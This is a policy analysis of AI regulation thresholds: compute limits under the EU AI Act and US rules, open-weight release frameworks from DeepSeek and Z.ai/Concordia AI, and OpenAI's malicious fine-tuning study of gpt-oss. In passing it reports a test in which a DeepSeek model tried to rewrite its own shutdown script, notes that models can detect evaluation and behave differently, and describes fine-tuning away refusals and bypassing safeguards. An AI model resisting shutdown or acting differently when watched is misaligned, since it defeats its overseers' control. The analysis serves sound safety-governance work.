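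Under the EU AI Act, the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B creates a presumption of "systemic risk", which brings extra duties on testing, security and reporting. DeepSeek-V3 used too little compute to trigger that presumption, but it roughly matched or outperformed Llama on three tests in DeepSeek's own technical report. V3 scored 88.5 against Llama's 88.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It led by 59.1 to 51.1 on the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond and by 90.2 to 73.8 on a set of competition mathematics problems. DeepSeek had an interest in these results, but the gaps in science and mathematics are large.

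Outsiders can do these calculations because both developers disclosed the numbers. For many closed models, Epoch AI has to estimate compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure. Errors of this size could easily put a model near a threshold on the wrong side of it.

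### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used compute thresholds to decide which developers had to report to the government. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, and the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. The Biden administration used 10^26 again in its export rules of January 2025.

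The EU's negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. The original draft regulated AI according to how people use it. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, lawmakers added the compute tests during the negotiations, after general-purpose models such as ChatGPT had appeared. Erben and colleagues think the drafters probably chose the 10^25 threshold to cover the most advanced models of the time. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2.1 × 10^25, fits that explanation.

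Heim and Koessler interpret the two thresholds as different choices about which models to cover. The US threshold covered only models beyond the existing frontier, while the EU threshold also covered models at the frontier. In their view, regulators acted because such models might be dangerous, without being sure that they were, so neither threshold should be read as the point where a particular danger begins.

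The Commission also uses 10^23 FLOP of training compute as one sign that a text-generating model is general-purpose. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's guidelines include a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The Commission estimates this model's training compute at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the threshold, which matches the result of multiplying parameters by tokens by six.

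### What the count misses

Better algorithms and training methods let DeepSeek-V3 match or outperform Llama with less than a tenth of the compute. As such improvements spread, increasingly capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold.

Distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) further weakens the link between training compute and capability, because the new model gains abilities developed in someone else's training run. Erben and colleagues describe a model with only 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data (text written by other models). This took about 2% of the original training compute.

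When a model is trained on another model's outputs, it is unclear how much of the other model's compute should count toward the threshold. The AI Act's introductory text includes synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate data that could be reused to train other models, partly because an auditor can't easily tell which model generated a dataset. This exclusion makes the rule workable, but a distilled model could then come close to the frontier while staying far below the threshold.

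Developers also now use more compute for reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which a model attempts tasks and the software rewards its successes. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because later training usually added about 1%. In their study a year later, Heim and Erben recommended counting all compute that directly contributes to the final weights. In the meantime, DeepSeek had used roughly 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on training after pretraining. Heim and Erben admit they would not have predicted this a year earlier.

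The simple formula can also miss most of the compute used in reinforcement learning, because it leaves out the attempts a model has to produce before it can learn from them. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11, or 540 times fewer, to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count both.

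A model can also give better answers if it uses more compute when answering, for example by reasoning in more steps or by making many attempts and choosing the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU rules, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging non-statutory approach all ignore this compute. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute to answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including compute at use in any measure of performance. That might work for hosted models, whose providers can record how much compute they use, but not for downloaded ones.

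ESM3, a biology model trained on protein data, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold but ten times the biological threshold in the revoked US order. Heim and Koessler write that specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many laboratories. They are also unsure whether compute predicts ability in this field, where data quality matters much more.

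### How many models will cross each line

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how many. They projected the total compute used for AI, which grows 4.1-fold a year in their central case, and assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models through 2026 and 30% from 2027. They then divided that share among larger and smaller models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with varied inputs. The table gives their median estimate of the total number of models released by the end of each year, and the range containing 90% of the results.

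| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These estimates include models that developers never offer in Europe and leave out modified versions that might count separately, so they are not forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate. The underlying database also covers only notable models, which probably makes the medians too low.

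The forecasts have so far been close to the observed counts. Epoch AI had found 24 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, against a forecast of 23. By mid-2025 its list had grown to 33, about halfway between the forecasts for the ends of 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22. Only two listed models had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Several others had no numerical estimate.

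Epoch AI's list stops in mid-2025, so it can't be used to test the forecasts for 2026. The largest runs may have grown more slowly than expected, though. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026, but the largest run in Epoch AI's summary of key findings is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Zero such models would still be within their range of zero to five, and labs may have stopped disclosing their largest runs.

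Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts about 30 notable models above the higher threshold of 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. A better count may come from the European Commission, which must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date under *Article 52* of the AI Act.

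### Ways to repair a fixed line

**Periodic updating.** The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when technology changes, but there are reasons both to lower it and to raise it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because the same ability now takes less compute. However, a lower threshold would cover more small developers. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because they bring more small developers above the threshold even if it stays the same. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, the $7 million run of 2024 would cost about $3.5 million in 2026.

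Erben and colleagues propose raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates for 2026, this would cut the number of models covered from 77 to 24. Officials would have time to examine each model properly, but Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be covered, and efficient models like DeepSeek-V3 would fall even further below the threshold. The change makes sense if the aim is to study new abilities at the frontier, but it would leave more models uncovered if the aim is to catch every one with a given dangerous ability.

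A regulator could set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, covering every new model within a factor of ten of it. Kumar and Manning's median estimate for the number of new models such a rule would cover stays between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, although the range for any one year is wide. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The workload stays steady, but models leave the scope of the rule without becoming any safer. A single run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would raise the threshold to 5 × 10^26 FLOP and exempt nearly every model whose compute is publicly known. Developers would also find it hard to plan if a competitor's secret project could move the threshold. Kumar and Manning describe a version that fixes the threshold for three months at a time, and Erben and colleagues suggest basing it on the trend across several frontier models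 instead of the single largest run.

A compute threshold that rises with the largest training runs is partly defensible for open weights. By the time the largest run uses ten times as much compute as a given model did, releasing that model's weights may add little risk. However, the size of a competitor's training run does not show what people can already download.

The European Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that compute is only one of the criteria in the relevant annex, which also include the model's abilities, its data and its number of users. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power for ESM3. The power would also cover an efficient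 general model like DeepSeek-V3.

A developer whose model is above the threshold may also try to show that it poses no systemic risk. Designation is the most precise of these corrections, but it is slow and less predictable for developers. It also relies partly on evidence that isn't available for open-weight models. Under one criterion, a model is presumed to have a large market impact once it has 10,000 registered business users, but people who download weights need not register with the developer.

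**Tests based on the company.** California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, sets a training threshold of 10^26 operations but reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliated companies. This spares a start-up that needs a large training run from the heavier duties. But the revenue test fits open weights poorly. If one company with $600 million in revenue and another with $60 million published identical models, only the first would have the heavier duties, even though users could do the same things with either model. A company that gives its models away may also have little revenue from them.

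A law could set its threshold by a developer's research spending instead of training compute. Spending would include reinforcement learning, synthetic data and failed experiments, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by moving work from one stage of training to another. But officials would have to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research, and obtain accounts from foreign parent companies. Like other tests based on the company, spending is also a better guide to who can afford to comply than to which releases are dangerous. A lab that cheaply distilled a competitor's model would stay below the threshold, while a rich company's harmless small models would be covered unless the law also included a test of the model itself.

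### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler would use compute to choose which developers must notify the government and test their models, then let the test results, rather than compute, determine which stricter safeguards a model needs. Their principle is that a crude metric should trigger only light duties that officials can reverse, while more burdensome ones need better evidence. Environmental regulators in the United States already work this way, carrying out a full risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level.

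*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who has called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the limited role they give compute. Their reply works for false alarms, because if a model above the threshold turns out to be harmless, its developer has lost some time and money on tests and can then drop the precautions.

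A compute threshold that triggers testing is much less useful for risky models that fall below it. Developers don't have to test these models, and once they release the weights, they can't recall them. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that improvements after pretraining were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. Since then, Bengio and colleagues have found that gains increasingly come after pretraining, although larger pretraining runs still help.

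A compute threshold is probably most useful as an early warning of new abilities. The first model to reach a dangerous level of skill is likely to be an expensive one from a leading lab, well above any sensible threshold, and officials could learn what to look for by testing it. Open-weight models that reach the same level some months later may need far less compute, so officials would have to check for the ability itself, even in models well below the threshold.

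## Capability thresholds and release tiers

A capability threshold is a measured level of dangerous ability above which duties or limits on release apply. It can apply to an efficient model that stays below every compute threshold, but only if the ability is measured well. A developer can calculate training compute from its own records, but a model's capabilities have to be tested, and tests of an open-weight model have to anticipate how other people will modify it after downloading it.

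Two detailed, voluntary schemes for making such decisions appeared in late 2026. In November, Tse and colleagues published the framework that Z.ai co-wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, and on 3 December DeepSeek published a policy for its own models.

### From tests to a decision

Setting a threshold starts with choosing the risk areas, because a threshold has no effect on an ability that nobody tests. DeepSeek chose four, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网): large-scale cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and loss of human control over the system. Tse and colleagues analyse misuse and accidents but leave out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

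A Concordia AI test of a DeepSeek model casts some doubt on that omission. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. A downloaded copy runs without those filters, so publishing weights might affect this risk too, though one result from one model isn't enough to be sure.

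Evaluators then test the model without the filters the developer applies when hosting it. This shows what a user gets by downloading the weights and running them unchanged. But the model may still refuse many requests, and evaluators learn little from a refusal about whether the model could have helped.

Evaluators can test for worst-case misuse by modifying a model as an attacker might. They train it to stop refusing, train it further on tasks close to the harm they are worried about, and give it tools such as web search. Tse and colleagues call this kind of test necessary before an open-weight release. They also want tests of other modifications, such as editing weights directly, merging two models or steering a model's internal activity while it runs.

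Next, evaluators run the same tests on reference models. Comparing the results with those of existing open-weight models helps estimate marginal risk, and comparing them with those of the best closed models shows whether the release would make frontier abilities downloadable. The developer can then publish the weights, restrict access, delay release, or keep the model on its own servers. Tse and colleagues recommend that the developer repeat the affected tests if it later changes the training data, the training method, the tools or the form of release.

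### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI provided the first prominent example in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI used a method they called malicious fine-tuning to estimate how dangerous a skilled, well-funded attacker could make the model.

For biology, the team collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss on them, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it to write and run code in "capture the flag" contests, where a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the results with those of other open-weight models and o3, one of OpenAI's closed models.

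The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both areas. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which its internal rules require stronger safeguards, so it concluded that even a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss would not reach that level. In biology, "High" means roughly that a model could give someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have added a little biological ability, but on most of the tests at least one existing model came close to it without malicious fine-tuning.

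OpenAI also asked outside experts to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked most urgent.

The study's main strength is that OpenAI measured the model an attacker might build, using better training tools than most attackers have. However, its conclusion depends on o3's rating, which OpenAI also produced. The study is also less reassuring now, because the developer of a model as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro could not use a comparison with o3 to show that the model is safe to release.

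DeepSeek has since adopted parts of the method. It commissioned Concordia AI to assess its V4-Pro-0813 model, and the results came out on 25 November 2026, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a report for the technology site Zhidx. DeepSeek's new policy also requires tests without filters before any release of weights. This test is weaker than OpenAI's, because a model without filters is still trained to refuse harmful requests, and press accounts of the policy don't mention malicious fine-tuning. Alibaba and Tencent have instead announced that they will reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models.

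### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones according to the risk that remains after safeguards. To place a model, its developer considers four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and what oversight exists there.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm with it.
- **Enabling capability:** the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them.
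- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example through fast software repairs or checks on DNA orders.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to release this year could therefore be acceptable next year if defences improve.

The developer assesses the threat source by profiling possible attackers before release. Ordinary users don't change the weights but can copy a published trick for getting past refusals. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine with public tools. Professional teams can fully retrain it and build software that uses it to carry out long tasks. Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to the original developer's.

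A profile like this is useful because developers need a different test for each group. If only a professional team could turn a model into a good hacking tool, a test that included only an afternoon of fine-tuning would miss the danger. But modified versions spread, so the developer can't treat the groups as separate, and the profile mainly shows who has to do the difficult work first.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
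|---|---|---|
| Green | Remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for modified versions | Publishes the weights with ordinary safety practices, documentation and a channel for reports |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and hosting sites | Releases in stages, gives access to vetted researchers or for specific uses, or offers hosted access while it assesses the weights |
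| Red | The model crosses a red line in any area | Suspends or postpones release until a new assessment |

The red lines come from an earlier document, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2026. The red lines describe unacceptable outcomes, and the framework's "yellow lines" are early warnings that a developer should strengthen its safeguards.

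The yellow zone is the hardest to adapt to open weights. Developers usually manage yellow-zone risks by controlling hosted access, so the developer of an open-weight model has to rely on safeguards that stay in the weights. Tse and colleagues think filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the most durable safeguard, because it is hard to use fine-tuning to teach a model what it never learned. A user could still supply the missing information through a search tool. "Unlearning", which is meant to remove knowledge after training, has done worse. Researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

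For this reason, Tse and colleagues would set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, though they don't propose how much lower. They would also scale the testing to the model's capability. A model that exceeds the most capable closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would get a simpler evaluation.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

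DeepSeek's policy is a 12-page summary of its internal rules. The company reaffirmed that it would keep publishing weights, but set conditions for its most capable models. On 4 December, one day after the document went up, Guancha noticed that it had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. Guancha reported no reason, so it's unclear whether DeepSeek still stands by this version.

DeepSeek's policy requires separate approvals for hosted access and open weights. A model may be safe enough to offer through an API with filters and monitoring but still too risky to publish. For the weights, DeepSeek compares each candidate with two sets of reference models and assigns it a tier. It does this separately in each risk area (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026), so a model with a mediocre overall score can still get a high tier for hacking.

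| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without filters, consideration of staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | No release unless a red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin, and the committee approves |

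The red-line analysis uses the red lines from the *Framework 2.0*, which fall into five types across the four areas. It covers the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability, but apparently not society's resilience, which Tse and colleagues added for open weights. For an L2 model, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that keep working after release.

DeepSeek's evaluators ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that form of release reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, uses deception to explain the difference between the first two: a model that can deceive people is less worrying if it has no tendency to do so. This distinction is sensible for a hosted model but less reassuring for published weights, because fine-tuning can change a model's tendencies much more easily than it can add new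 abilities.

The evaluators then record each hazard's severity and likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions. Recording the cumulative contribution addresses the problem of many small increments adding up, but DeepSeek has not said what total would stop a release.

DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It may pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It promises a model card for each model it releases, covering the risks assessed, the main test results and the reasons for releasing.

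### One model under both schemes

Heron is a hypothetical model whose developer wants to publish its weights. Evaluators score it from 0 to 100 in each risk area, where a higher score means more dangerous ability. The scores here are invented.

| Risk area | Heron without filters | Heron fine-tuned for harm | Strongest open-weight model | Closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 71 | 84 | 64 | 82 |
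| Chemical and biological | 52 | 57 | 61 | 75 |
| Harmful manipulation | 60 | 62 | 66 | 70 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 43 | 45 | 60 |

Under DeepSeek's scheme, Heron without filters is L1 in three areas. It is L2 in cyberattacks, where it scores 71, above the strongest open-weight model and below closed frontier models. The developer can offer hosted access once it has approved that separately. Before publishing the weights, the developer has to analyse the red lines, add safeguards, consider a staged release and get the committee's approval.

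If the evaluators use the fine-tuned score of 84 instead, Heron is above the closed frontier and becomes L3, where the default is to keep the weights private. The choice of test therefore matters as much as the choice of tiers, and a rule that does not specify the test lets the developer pick the more convenient result.

Evaluators must also decide whether to fine-tune the reference models. Suppose fine-tuning for harm would raise the strongest open-weight model's hacking score from 64 to 80. Heron's lead is 7 points if the evaluators fine-tune neither model, 4 if they fine-tune both, and 20 if they fine-tune only Heron. Treating both models the same way gives the best estimate of what the release adds. OpenAI's biology comparison resembled the 20-point case, so it probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to its rivals. This error was on the side of caution, because it weakened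 OpenAI's case for release.

To place Heron in a zone, its developer starts from the fine-tuned score of 84 and considers who could reach that score. Suppose a skilled developer could do so on one machine, and many companies take months to install software patches. The risk from modified versions is then not broadly acceptable, which rules out green. Suppose also that the red line is at 90, where a model can break into well-defended networks without human help. Heron falls below that line, so it is yellow. Its developer could give security firms early access, move to downloads for approved users, and then publish the weights once the firms have fixed the worst flaws.

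If DeepSeek's evaluators use the score without filters, both schemes lead to a slower release with early access for defenders. The results would differ if another lab published an open-weight model that scored 85 in hacking. Heron would then drop to L1 on either score, and its developer could publish after the ordinary assessment. It wouldn't automatically leave the other scheme's yellow zone, because its abilities, the possible attackers and the state of society's defences would be much the same.

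### Where the thresholds fail

A worst-case test shows only what the evaluators managed to achieve, so it seems too generous to call the result an upper bound on what attackers could do, as Tse and colleagues do. If a team raises Heron's score from 71 to 84, an attacker with better data or more patience might raise it to 90. Cheaper fine-tuning methods may also appear a year after release. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

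The defence is that a test with malicious fine-tuning is still far better than one without. Such a test is also known to underestimate a model's capabilities, so a regulator can compensate by setting a lower threshold.

Self-assessment is harder to correct for. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from its management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the company may invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Several of those teams want releases to succeed. DeepSeek keeps the staff who evaluate models separate from those who manage releases, ChinaTechNews reports, and it has used Concordia AI, which shows that it will accept outside testing. But 刘 doubts whether companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and that doubt looks reasonable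 because the document disappeared after one day.

There is a good case for having developers test their own models. They can test a model before anyone else has seen it, and they already know things about it that an outside body would need months to learn. These reasons give weaker support to letting developers decide alone what the results mean.

Thresholds that depend on other models have a different weakness, because they rise whenever a rival releases a stronger model. DeepSeek's line between L1 and L2 moves with the strongest open-weight model. This is defensible, since anyone can already download that model, and holding back a weaker one would mostly inconvenience honest users. The line between L2 and L3 moves with closed models, which is much harder to justify. If a closed lab launches a hosted model that scores 92 in hacking, the fine-tuned Heron falls from L3 to L2, even though the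 launch gives attackers nothing new to download. Many of them may be unable to use the new model for attacks.

The L1 tier has another gap because, according to press accounts, only L2 and L3 models need a red-line analysis. If one careless developer publishes a model that scores 93, above the imagined red line of 90, every later model that scores 91 or 92 would be L1. DeepSeek could still refuse to release such a model under its general rule against unacceptable risk, but the tiers would not require it to check. A simple fix would be to allow L1 releases only when the reference model is itself below the red line.

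An advantage of relative tiers is that developers can apply them now. Nobody has established the test score at which a model could cause a catastrophe, but anyone with the tests can find out which of two models scores higher. The tiers also adjust as the technology advances, without an amendment, and they direct the most scrutiny to the release that would first give the public a new level of ability.

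The zones avoid the problem of a moving threshold but depend heavily on judgement. Two honest developers could weigh the four factors differently and place the same model in different zones, and an outsider would struggle to show that either was wrong. Resilience is especially hard to judge. A developer might reason that banks in rich countries can cope with a better hacking model, but once the weights are published, hospitals in poorer countries will face the same model. A cautious developer would judge resilience by the least prepared places where the model could do serious harm, which would keep many models out of the green zone.

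Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows how much discretion remains. The model went through the staged release that Tse and colleagues recommend, but Fasano and colleagues later bypassed its safeguards with simple tricks. The delay may still have helped the security partners who had early access.

Defenders of the zones can fairly reply that harm depends on the conditions in which a model is released as well as on the model itself. A scheme that ignored resilience would treat a model that finds software flaws the same way whether companies repair them in a day or in six months. It would also give governments and companies no credit for improving their defences.

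Neither scheme sets a size for the safety margin. DeepSeek requires a margin for L3 models but relies on expert judgement instead of a number, and does not commit to publishing the full analysis. Heron's margin appears to be 6 points, the difference between its fine-tuned score of 84 and the red line at 90. If better-equipped attackers could add another 3 to 10 points, the true margin is somewhere between 3 points and minus 4, and an evaluator could honestly document either figure.

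Engineers often set safety margins from long records of failures, but no such record exists for models with published weights. Rule writers may be right that a precise number today would be false precision. But a developer can at least publish how much fine-tuning it did, how much the score rose with each extra round, and how much further increase it allowed for. The margin should be larger if the score was still rising when the tests stopped.

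### How a government could use such schemes

The lightest option is to require each developer to publish and follow its own framework. Officials would not have to decide what counts as dangerous, and outsiders could compare a company's promises with its releases. The law could also require companies to keep old versions public and explain any changes, which would have been useful when DeepSeek's policy disappeared. But a developer could write a lenient framework and still comply, and a promise to act when risks are "unacceptable" is almost impossible to break.

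A government could go further and set the tests. For open weights, it could require developers to test their models without filters and after malicious fine-tuning, set a minimum budget for that fine-tuning, and require the reference models to be fine-tuned in the same way. An official institute could publish the reference scores every few months, so that developers would no longer choose which models theirs are compared with. The institute would have to keep some questions secret, because developers can tune models to public tests and good questions about weapons are dangerous to publish. Fixed tests also become outdated quickly, and if the institute fell a year behind, developers would be passing tests that no longer measured the main danger.

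Governments could also accredit independent evaluators, much as they license financial auditors. This would help small developers that can't run a malicious fine-tuning study themselves, and it would reduce the problems of self-assessment. Accreditation rules would need to address conflicts of interest in a small field. Concordia AI assessed DeepSeek's model on commission and also helped to write the red lines that DeepSeek applies. These ties do not make Concordia AI's findings wrong, but a regulator would want to decide which ties are acceptable before relying on an evaluator's findings. Evaluators would also need the full weights before release, so they would need security good enough to prevent a leak.

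Finally, a government could set the limit itself. The public bears much of the risk from a release, which is a strong argument for letting a public body decide how much risk is acceptable, at least for dangers such as biological weapons, where one mistake could kill many people. NTIA's grid of skills and materials was an early outline of how officials might set such a limit. However, there is still little evidence to support any exact limit, and a national limit would not stop a foreign lab from publishing its model weights.

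A fixed limit would also block a model that adds nothing to what people can already download. Officials could allow exceptions for such models, but each exception would bring back the relative test and its moving baseline. It would be better to use the two kinds of threshold for different purposes. Officials can compare a model with others to decide how much testing its release needs, since a mistake in that decision would do little harm. They should use a fixed limit on dangerous capabilities to decide whether anyone may publish the model, and a developer who wants an exception should have to show that the harm is already as easy to cause without its model.

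## Legal duties and exemptions for open releases

Two statutes in force in December 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, set duties for companies that release the largest general-purpose models. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. None of the three bans open-weight releases. All three use training compute to help decide which developers have the heaviest duties, and let those developers write their own capability thresholds.

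Two imaginary American companies show how the laws differ. Osprey has annual revenue of $900 million and has trained a model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, above every compute threshold in these laws. Wren has annual revenue of $40 million and has trained a model using 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Wren's model counts as a general-purpose model in the EU, but it is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and both states' thresholds. Both companies are about to publish their models' weights, Wren under a standard open-source licence.

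### What a provider owes in the EU

The AI Act puts its duties on the "provider", roughly the company or person that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. A free release counts as placing a model on the market if it is part of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that uploading weights to a public library also counts, and that the provider is then the developer, not the library. Being American does not exempt Osprey and Wren.

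The official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires every provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 53(2) exempts providers of free and open-source models from the first two duties, and Article 54(6) exempts them from appointing a representative.

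| Duty | Wren (open source, no systemic risk) | Osprey (systemic risk, open or closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | Yes |

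The waiver rests on the idea that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been transparent. The duties on training data and copyright remain because little can be learned from the weights about the data or how the developer handled copyright. The waiver does not apply to models with systemic risk because a licence does not make a dangerous model safer.

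The second part of this reasoning is stronger than the first. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the technical documentation covers the training process, the computing resources and the energy used. Nobody can reliably work these out from the weights, so officials may know less about Wren's model than about a closed model of the same size. Wren has no standing duty to document its training compute, even though the waiver depends on that figure. The Commission can still ask for it.

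The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. The official text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, shows no change to Article 53. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content without the subject's consent, from 2 December 2026. That ban could affect modified image generators, but it applies to AI systems, and its effect on weights released on their own is less clear.

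### What counts as free and open source

The Commission's guidelines set three tests for the waiver. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It can require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. It can't limit the model to research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require an extra licence once a product has a certain number of users. The Commission accepts narrow safety terms, such as a ban on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if they are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. A developer can also verify users before they download the model, as long as the verification doesn't discriminate unfairly.

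The developer also can't charge for the model, directly or indirectly. The Commission counts it as charging if academics use the model free but businesses pay, if users must buy support to get access, or if the only copy is on a site that makes money from advertising. It also counts collecting users' personal data in exchange for access, unless the developer needs the data purely for security. Optional paid services are allowed, so Wren could publish its weights and sell hosted access.

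The last test requires the weights and information on the model's architecture and use to be public, in enough detail for others to run the model and build on it.

Kimi K3 would probably fail the EU test, because some businesses need a separate agreement with Moonshot to use it, and the guidelines disqualify models that require separate commercial licences. But a developer can pass without publishing its training data or training code, both of which matter under the Open Source Initiative's definition. The EU test is therefore stricter about licences than about disclosure, which suits the many developers who use a permissive licence and keep their data secret.

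A foreign developer can also avoid the Act by clearly excluding the EU from its licence. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. This closes a loophole, but the company would have to document a model it did not train and might have no way to get the information it needs.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model take on none of these duties. In the Commission's view, a downstream developer becomes a provider only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

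For Osprey's model, a third is 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $47 million at the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler estimated. For Wren's model, it is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost a little under $1 million. The European Commission concedes that few modifications may currently be this large and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. If Osprey and Wren kept their compute secret, the rule would become 20 times stricter for people who modify Osprey's model and 40 times stricter for people who modify Wren's.

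A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its changes and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties.

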